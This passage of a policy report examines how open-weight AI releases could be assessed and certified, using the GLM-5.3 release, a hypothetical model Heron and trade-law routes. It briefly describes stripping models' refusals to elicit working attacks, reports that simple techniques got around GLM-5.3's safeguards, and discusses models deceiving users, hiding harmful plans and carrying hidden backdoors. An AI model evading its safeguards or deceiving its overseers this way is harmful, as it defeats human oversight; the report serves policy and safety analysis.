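- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible, especially a skill that attackers would otherwise lack.
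- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues assign no scores and want assessors to make one overall judgement.

One classification divides potential misusers into four groups by skill and resources. Ordinary users rely on published tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and the best-resourced groups have money and expertise comparable to the original developer's. Assessors can't treat the groups as separate, because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has modified.

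Open-weight models therefore get lower thresholds, so a model counts as too dangerous at a lower level of capability. Publishing the weights gives all four groups access at once, without a provider to screen them, and assessors have to judge the most dangerous version that someone could make. Tse and colleagues accept that the thresholds might rise again if the user community proves good at finding and fixing threats. They don't estimate how much lower the thresholds should start.

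The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as staged release or access for approved researchers. In the red zone, the model has crossed a "red line" (an unacceptable outcome), and the developer suspends the release until a new assessment. The red lines come from a companion framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

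Heron, a hypothetical model, is good at finding software flaws. As shipped, it refuses almost every request to write an attack. After testers remove the refusals and train it on hacking exercises, it produces working attacks for 30 of 100 known flaws. The best open model already available does so for 20.

1. *Enabling capability.* The assessor uses the figure of 30, because a capable attacker would also remove the refusals. The comparison with the older model suggests that Heron adds ten attacks.
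2. *Threat source.* Heron needs an expensive server, which excludes most amateurs at first. A professional team could publish a compressed version without refusals, so the assessor has to count amateurs too.
3. *Deployment environment.* Criminals could run Heron on their own machines, where nobody would log their requests.
4. *Societal resilience.* Most web browsers update automatically within days, but hospitals may take months to update their equipment. Heron is therefore much more dangerous to hospitals.

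An assessor might put Heron in the yellow zone. The developer could give it to security firms and the makers of the affected software, offer a monitored hosted version, and retest it once most users had the fixes. Heron might then move to green. If Heron could break into a well-defended power company without human help, it would probably belong in red.

The framework does not specify whether 30 attacks out of 100 is a yellow result, so another assessor could decide that ten extra attacks are a small addition and rate Heron green on the same evidence. It is also unclear whose resilience counts, since criminals could use Heron against the least prepared hospital in any country.

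### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments, and according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, only they could use the features for exploiting flaws.

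Z.AI released the full model's weights in late August. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze, gives the date as 25 August, while KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives it as 28 August. Z.AI released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, separately. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the Flash weights were public while the full model's were still on hold.

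Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. Concordia was not a neutral observer, since it wrote its framework with Z.AI, used GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and thanked Wagner for feedback.

The two-week delay gave defenders a short head start. By the day of the announcement, Z.AI's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Unless Z.AI had reported many of them earlier, developers had little time to write fixes and even less to get them to users. Open models have also helped defenders directly. According to Axios, Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping.

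*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks as protections that Z.AI added. Only the training stays with the weights once they are published. Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the published model.

Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber skills "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The two share a base model, and all the gains came from additional training.

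This shows how hard it is to estimate a worst case. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a group with enough money and expertise could in principle have trained it in the same way. To estimate how dangerous GLM-5.2 could become, an assessor would have had to foresee an improvement that surprised the model's own developer. The improvement also supports Tse and colleagues' recommendation that developers repeat the relevant safety tests after any material change in training, even if the underlying model stays the same.

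The model card reports many capability scores but no results from the safety evaluation that justified the two-week delay, so outsiders can't tell from it what Z.AI changed in that time or why it considered the model ready. The framework lists staged release as a treatment for the yellow zone, but doesn't specify whether a model must reach green before the final stage or which zone GLM-5.3 was in.

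The three sets of criteria could have led to different decisions about GLM-5.3. The model was only slightly ahead of other open models at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark against 80.0% for Kimi K3. It led by much more on ExploitBench, with 54.4% against 32.2%. By the test that Thinking Machines applied to Inkling, the CyberGym result suggests little added risk, but the ExploitBench result would be hard to dismiss. *Beyond the Binary* would base the decision on a threshold that no institute has set.

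Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing a model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that outperforms them needs an outside audit, one at the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below needs only simplified checks. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by less than a percentage point on CyberGym but trailed both by more than 20 points on ExploitBench, so its category depends on the benchmark. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it as the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. If "well below" includes a model half a year behind, a developer could skip the outside audit for a model that can attack current web browsers.

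GLM-5.3's licence has an unusual safety condition. The licence largely follows the permissive MIT licence, noze explains, but requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.AI security review before they sell access to the model as a service. The condition targets large hosting companies, which can monitor their customers. It also lets Z.AI decide what the review covers and gives the company power over potential competitors. The model would probably count as Weights Available under the G7's labels, because the licence restricts some commercial users. The smaller Flash version has a standard MIT licence.

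Independent evidence about GLM-5.3 arrived only after its release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), published by Z.AI's competitor Anthropic, that simple techniques often got around the model's safeguards. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

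### The criteria side by side

The six parts of a designation show how far each proposal is from a status that someone could award:

| Part | *Beyond the Binary* | Thinking Machines | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | The release of an advanced model | The company's own models and the defences around them | The release of a frontier open-weight model, including modified versions |
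| Criteria | Danger thresholds for specific threats, not yet set | Little added risk beyond existing open models; readiness of defenders | Danger weighed against society's resilience; red and yellow lines |
| Who assesses | Safety institutes set the standards; developers apply them before release | The company, with outside testers | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models |
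| Evidence | Safety cases and tests of specific threats | Internal and outside tests; versions trained to comply with harmful requests | Attacks on the model's safeguards; audits with full access; comparison with existing tools |
| What the holder gains | Permission for wider access | A decision to widen access | Full release in the green zone |
| How the status ends | No procedure | No stop conditions yet | Move to the red zone; after release, hosting platforms and others must respond |

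The table mainly shows decisions about access. No proposal offers developers money, legal protection or a public mark. A developer that fails its own assessment therefore loses only the freedom to publish, and can regain it by changing the assessment. A body that wanted to award a status would have to supply the reward and a procedure for withdrawing it.

### Why there are no numerical thresholds

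None of the three proposals gives a number above which a developer must not publish a model, though for different reasons. *Beyond the Binary* gives first priority to finding out what open models can do in specific threat scenarios, and leaves the thresholds to safety institutes. Thinking Machines wants to learn from its early releases before it publishes detailed conditions. Tse and colleagues think the four dimensions must be judged together, and warn that estimates of the remaining risk are especially uncertain for open-weight models because nobody knows how long safeguards will last.

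A limit on benchmark scores needs to be chosen carefully. If an institute had forbidden the release of open models that scored above 50% on ExploitBench, it would have stopped GLM-5.3 and allowed Kimi K3, but no study has shown that real damage rises sharply at 50%. Developers could also train a model to score 49%, and the institute would have to revise the limit as defences improved.

A developer can commit to limits on a release without claiming to know exactly when a model becomes dangerous. Before testing starts, it could publish which test results would make it delay or cancel the release. Outsiders could then check whether it kept its word, which they could not do for GPT-2 because OpenAI released it in 2019 without such a threshold. If the developer later thought the limit was too strict, it would have to say so publicly and explain why.

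### Developers as their own judges

Thinking Machines and Z.AI decided when to publish their own models. Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed, but neither company has described letting them stop a release. Thinking Machines summarised its outside testers' findings in a few sentences, without scores. Z.AI's partners included Tsinghua University, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), and Z.AI grew out of research at Tsinghua. The partners helped test the model on real software, which is valuable but different from independently judging whether to publish it.

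Tse and colleagues argue that developers' internal controls are the foundation of a responsible release, since developers make the decisions that can't be undone. They consider these controls insufficient because fine-tuners, hosting platforms and product makers need their own procedures. China's national standards committee has made a similar recommendation. Tse and colleagues also rely on outsiders to check developers' claims once the weights are public, which is too late to stop that release.

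*Beyond the Binary* would give public institutes more authority but doesn't explain how they would make a developer accept their thresholds. It acknowledges that the institutes have different priorities, with the British institute concentrating on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular applications, and that the American institute's future was uncertain. If the three institutes reached different verdicts, a developer would have reason to cite the most favourable one.

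### Loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave one major danger, loss of control, out of their list of risks from open release. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's intentions and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this more likely or more severe than offering the same model as a hosted service. They would add it to the list if such evidence appeared.

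The exclusion makes some sense for a framework about what openness adds. A model that tries to deceive its users may do so wherever it runs, and open weights can help researchers find out why. But a plausible argument against the exclusion is that nobody could switch off every copy of a published model if it behaved dangerously.

The framework is also not entirely consistent about loss of control, which is missing from its list of risks. It adopts red lines for it from its companion, so a model that crossed one should still fall into the red zone. It also calls for developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, because a model could form a harmful plan while its visible answers looked harmless. An assessor would therefore still need to test for loss of control. Apollo Research's tests of Inkling show that a developer can include this testing in its work before publishing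 the weights.

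## Ways a designation could enter international rules, 2025 to 2026

No published treaty draft appears to name a "responsible open-source" model or promise one special treatment. The closest wording comes from the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, which asked governments to designate open-source AI safety as an area for international collaboration. That would put the subject on diplomats' agendas without designating any particular model as responsible.

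A designation would probably have to enter international rules through trade law, a certification scheme, government purchasing or a future safety treaty. Governments have so far agreed on little that would help it do so.

### What governments have agreed

Ministers from APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States and China, met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. In their statement (APEC, 2026), they encouraged members to back open-source AI with "strong security assurance" at every stage from development to deployment. Officials at an APEC forum on AI repeated the sentence the next day. Neither text defines strong security assurance or names anyone to check for it.

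Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called its statement the first from APEC on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thought the statement's wording gave hesitant governments a way to test and verify open models before using them.

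The APEC sentence is probably the closest thing to a designation that both Washington and Beijing have endorsed, because it singles out some open models as deserving support. But the two governments may interpret it differently. In computing, "security assurance" usually means grounds for confidence that a product resists attack. A model could meet that standard and still explain how to make a nerve agent. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both security and safety, so Chinese officials may read the phrase more broadly.

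The United States and China also held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

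Expectations for November were mixed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

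Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but gave few details. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent later described an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. None of the outcomes he described concerned open-weight models. At the APEC leaders' meeting there, Trump had opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

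UN bodies have addressed open models more directly, but they can only advise. The UN's scientific panel called for shared risk thresholds, which a designation would need to mean the same thing in Brazil as in Japan. The November study by Lopez Conte concerns armed groups and other malicious non-state groups. Such groups don't sign treaties, so international rules can affect them only indirectly, by changing what developers publish.

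China also has domestic guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. Earlier versions warned that flaws in a base model can pass to the models built on it, which is one of the main problems for any certificate covering open weights. The framework doesn't bind other countries, but Chinese negotiators could draw on it when proposing an international standard.

### A technical standard that trade law tells states to use

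The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how members may regulate products. A government that introduces a mandatory technical rule must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. If the rule follows the standard and serves a recognised aim such as safety, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although other members can try to prove otherwise.

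A body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could write a standard for testing open-weight models. The standard could specify how testers should attack the model, how much computing power they need, which dangerous skills they measure and what they must report. No country would have to regulate open models, but a WTO member that did would normally have to base its rules on the standard, so a shared definition could spread without a new treaty.

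A government that reserved the name "responsible open-source AI" for models meeting its own criteria could face a complaint at the WTO if an international standard defined the term differently. Peru brought a similar complaint over tinned fish. European rules reserved the word "sardines" for a single species, but the international food standard allowed sellers to use it for a related Pacific fish, which Peru exported, if they added a qualifier such as "Pacific". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru because the European rule was not based on that standard.

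In a case about American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that an international standards body must be open to all members on equal terms. The G7's openness labels, which the Open Source Initiative helped to draft, would probably not qualify as an international standard because only a few governments took part in the decision.

The agreement may also not cover model weights, because it applies to goods and WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded file is a good. If downloading a model counts as a service, a different agreement applies. Under that agreement, following an international standard helps a government defend its rule, but the agreement does not require the government to base the rule on one. Enforcement is weak under either agreement. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, and since then a government that loses a case has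 been able to block the ruling by appealing.

An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, while the best open models trail closed ones by months. A standard that listed forbidden benchmark scores would be out of date before it was published. The drafters would do better to specify the testing method in the standard and let a smaller committee update the tests and comparison models every few months. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standards for open release, so the drafters would also have little established practice to work from.

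AI developers can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI. A company could have excellent procedures on paper and still publish a dangerous model, so the certificate can't replace a test of the weights.

### Mutual recognition of certificates

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test result without repeating the test. The closest precedent in computing is the Common Criteria, a shared method for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests the product, a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept it. About 30 countries belong. Some accept certificates without issuing any, so a country can benefit without having its own laboratories.

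The members also periodically check each other's certification bodies, but in 2014 they narrowed automatic recognition to fairly basic evaluations and to tests they had written jointly for a particular type of product. A member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own laws, and products that protect classified information get special treatment.

This is a discouraging precedent for advanced AI, because testing whether a model can help make a weapon is closer to the demanding evaluations that members stopped recognising automatically. China, whose developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, isn't a member.

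One advantage of open weights over firewalls is that other governments can repeat the test on the published model and find out if the original laboratory was careless or lenient.

### One certificate from release to withdrawal

Suppose ten countries set up a similar arrangement for open-weight models. A developer in country A has trained Plover, a fictional language model with 80 billion weights.

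**Release.** In March the developer gives the unpublished weights to country A's national laboratory. The laboratory removes Plover's refusals and trains it on hacking and weapons tasks, using 5 billion tokens of text. It finds that even this version adds little to what people can already do with three named open models. The national body then issues a certificate recording the date, the three models and the hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The developer then publishes Plover. A hospital group in country B that needs a certified model can choose it without further testing by B's authorities.

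In June a company in country B fine-tunes Plover on 100 million tokens of Portuguese medical notes, so the derivative's hash no longer matches. Under the Common Criteria, a certificate covers only the version that the laboratory evaluated, and a major change requires a new evaluation. Applying that rule strictly to AI models would leave most useful derivatives without a certificate. Letting every derivative inherit the status would be worse, since someone could train Plover to write malware and keep the certificate.

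In the original test, Country A's laboratory tried to make Plover dangerous by training it on 50 times as much text as the company used. If the company's data contains nothing about weapons or hacking, its version is unlikely to be more dangerous than the laboratory's version, which passed. As a compromise, the ten countries could let such derivatives keep the safety status if their makers signed a declaration about the data and the amount of training.

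This would work only because the laboratory tested Plover without its refusals. If the certificate had depended on how often Plover refused harmful requests, even the company's harmless medical notes could have invalidated it. Either way, the certificate would not show that the new version gives good medical advice, so the hospital would have to test that separately.

In this invented example, researchers in country C discover in November a training method that enables Plover to break into water companies' control systems. Nobody at country A's laboratory had thought of the method. In a real case, Z.AI was surprised by how much additional training improved the hacking skills of its GLM model.

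Country A's laboratory confirms the finding, the national body withdraws the certificate, and the other nine governments receive an alert. Public buyers stop choosing Plover, large hosting platforms remove it, and the derivatives that had kept its status lose that status. But people have already downloaded 200,000 copies. If they delete 95% of them, 10,000 remain, and criminals are especially likely to keep theirs. Those copies work as before, and anyone who has one can upload it again under another name.

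Withdrawing a certificate also affects people who did nothing wrong. The hospital group would never train Plover to attack a water company, but it may have to replace a working system. The arrangement could give existing users a fixed period to switch and protect them from liability for relying on the certificate while it was valid.

The ten governments might disagree about the danger. Country A could hesitate because Plover's developer is an important employer, while country C wants to act at once. If the issuing country alone can withdraw a certificate, the other nine have to wait or use their legal exceptions. The delay would be shorter if any two national laboratories could suspend a certificate until the members had reviewed it.

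The finding would be most useful for the next release. Laboratories could add the new training method to their tests and apply it to models before developers publish them. The certificates could also expire after six months, so that new buyers don't rely on a comparison with outdated models. The only opportunity to keep Plover's weights from spreading was in March.

### A condition of public purchasing

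Governments can require a certificate when they buy AI systems, even without a treaty. Purchasing rules helped make the Common Criteria important. From July 2002, US policy required agencies buying commercial security products for national-security systems to choose ones evaluated under the Common Criteria or a comparable approved scheme, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to pay for the tests.

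A purchasing condition would become an international rule if enough governments adopted the same one. The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement would encourage this, since its members must not write specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade and should base them on international standards where appropriate. But the agreement binds only the WTO members that have joined it. These include the United States, the European Union and Japan, but not China, which applied in 2007. The agreement also has a national security exception, which a government could easily invoke for AI.

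A ministry can often download an open model for free, so a rule that applied only to purchases would not cover it. The rule would have to cover any model the ministry uses, including those in products and hosting services it pays for.

Government purchasing is probably the quickest of the four routes. A single government could start, and others could copy its requirements. This would give developers, including those in countries with no testing law, a reason to have their models tested before release. But it would do nothing about developers who don't want government customers.

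### An exemption in a safety treaty

A safety treaty could reduce some duties for models that hold a designation, but the benefit would depend on what those duties were. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. Eight of the jurisdictions studied had negotiated or signed it. The convention requires governments to address the risks of AI systems in general but creates no duties aimed at general-purpose models, so there is little in it from which an open-weight model could be exempt.

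A stricter treaty would make an exemption more valuable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would apply above a training compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it found the risks unacceptable.

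An exemption from the model audit would be self-defeating, because developers could escape scrutiny by publishing their weights, a step nobody can reverse. A more sensible clause would apply only after a model had passed its audit and the developer had published the weights. It would exempt the developer from the part of the information-security audit that deals with theft of those weights, since there is little point in checking how well a company guards a published file. The security audit would still have to cover the company's unpublished models, and the company would still have to report new dangers.

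The institutes could also pause the original developer's training of a stronger version of an open-weight model, but they couldn't stop someone abroad from continuing to train the published one. Each government would have to enforce the pause against its own companies, and small groups using modest compute might escape notice. An institute unsure about a model would therefore have good reason to order the pause before the weights are published.

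*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone the development of AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. According to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), governments would monitor training runs above one threshold, prohibit them above another, and restrict some research. MIRI compares the draft to the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

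A "responsible" status would have almost no role for the most powerful models under such a treaty, because developers could not legally train them. It might help with weaker models, for example by showing that a published model was a poor starting point for prohibited research. Showing this would require a different test from whether the model can help a criminal today. Governments that fear superintelligence would want to know how much a release speeds up AI research, which most existing criteria for open models don't measure.

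### Protectionism

Governments could use a designation to favour their own companies. On 1 September 2026, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which aims to increase the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from "foreign adversary" countries. *GT Voice* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused Washington of turning technology into a geopolitical battleground. The newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese models, but the editorial is right that a rule based on a model's origin doesn't measure what the model can do.

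Some concerns depend on where a developer is based. A government might worry that a foreign state had pressured a company to hide a backdoor in its model, a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular signal. Tests can easily miss backdoors, so banning the model from military systems may be reasonable even if it passed every test. Whether it is irresponsible to publish the model is a separate judgement, and a designation should keep the two separate so that the same evidence produces the same result for American and Chinese developers.

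Neutrally worded rules can still be unfair. The tuna dispute, which lasted about ten years, was over Mexico's claim that the American labelling conditions put its fishing fleet at a disadvantage, even though they never mentioned Mexico. An AI standard could have a similar effect if it accepted only laboratories in allied countries, or required access to unpublished weights that a Chinese company could not safely hand to an American agency. Letting each developer choose among several approved laboratories would help, provided that others could check the result after release.

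### Large developers and poorer countries

Testing costs could favour the largest companies. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing power. If certifiers tried to match that, testing might cost 1% as much as developing a $100 million model, but more than a university's entire budget for a small one. Large companies can also afford to send staff to years of standards meetings, where they might argue for tests that competitors can't afford, or for easy ones that their own models will pass.

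Both problems are manageable if the full test applies only to models that show advanced capabilities in a cheap initial check. A public fund, financed by fees that rise with each developer's revenue, could pay the laboratories that test those models. Developers would then have less power over the people judging their models.

The UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they would have to rely on certificates from elsewhere. The Common Criteria allow this, but a country that accepts certificates without issuing them has less influence over what they measure. This is a bigger problem for poorer countries, because a laboratory in a rich country may assess a model's risks assuming local defences that poorer countries don't have.

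An error in the other direction could also harm mainly poorer countries. A designation might exclude a free Chinese model that a health ministry already uses in a local language. If a development bank then made certification a condition of its loans, the ministry might have to pay for an American model that works less well for its patients. China could offer an alternative scheme, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, already describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Two rival certificates would be less useful than one, since developers could choose whichever was easier to get.

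Votes on the standard would help poorer countries, but they also need people who can judge the technical proposals. Several countries could share a regional laboratory that tests models in their languages and against the defences they have. The laboratory might find that a model is acceptable in most places but that its release should be delayed so that particular hospitals or power companies can prepare.

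### Why open weights might suit cooperation between the United States and China

Rivals can test a published model without revealing secrets to each other. An American and a Chinese laboratory can download the same file, check that the hashes match, run the same tests and compare results. Neither has to let inspectors into its data centres. If one laboratory reports that a model can't write working attacks and the other shows that it can, outside experts can repeat the experiment. This fits the Center for Data Innovation's call for tests that governments can trust "even between countries with strained relationships".

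The two governments also share an interest in keeping dangerous models from criminals. A gang could use such a model to shut down hospitals in Shanghai or Chicago, wherever the model's developer is based. *The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety that the restrictions are meant to protect. This argument is stronger against bans than against testing models before release.

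The case for cooperation is much weaker before a model is published, when testing matters most. A Chinese company is unlikely to give unreleased weights to the US government, and American companies would be just as reluctant to give theirs to the Chinese government. Some test results would also be sensitive, because a detailed report on how testers made a model dangerous could show others how to do it.

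Wider relations between the United States and China are also poor. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said that an American lead was the best defence against them. Hedlin also emphasises competition, urging the United States to develop safer open models so that it doesn't cede the field to China.

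A modest arrangement could still work. The two governments would agree on a testing method, and each would apply it to its own developers' models before release. They would publish a short summary of the results with the weights. The other government's laboratory would then repeat the tests and could report a serious discrepancy through the incident channel. The second test would come too late to recall the model, but a country whose laboratory repeatedly missed dangers would find it harder to get its next certificate accepted.

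Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices. That would be enough to begin, and it wouldn't require Trump to accept global regulation. IANS reported that Rubio expected AI to come up at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.
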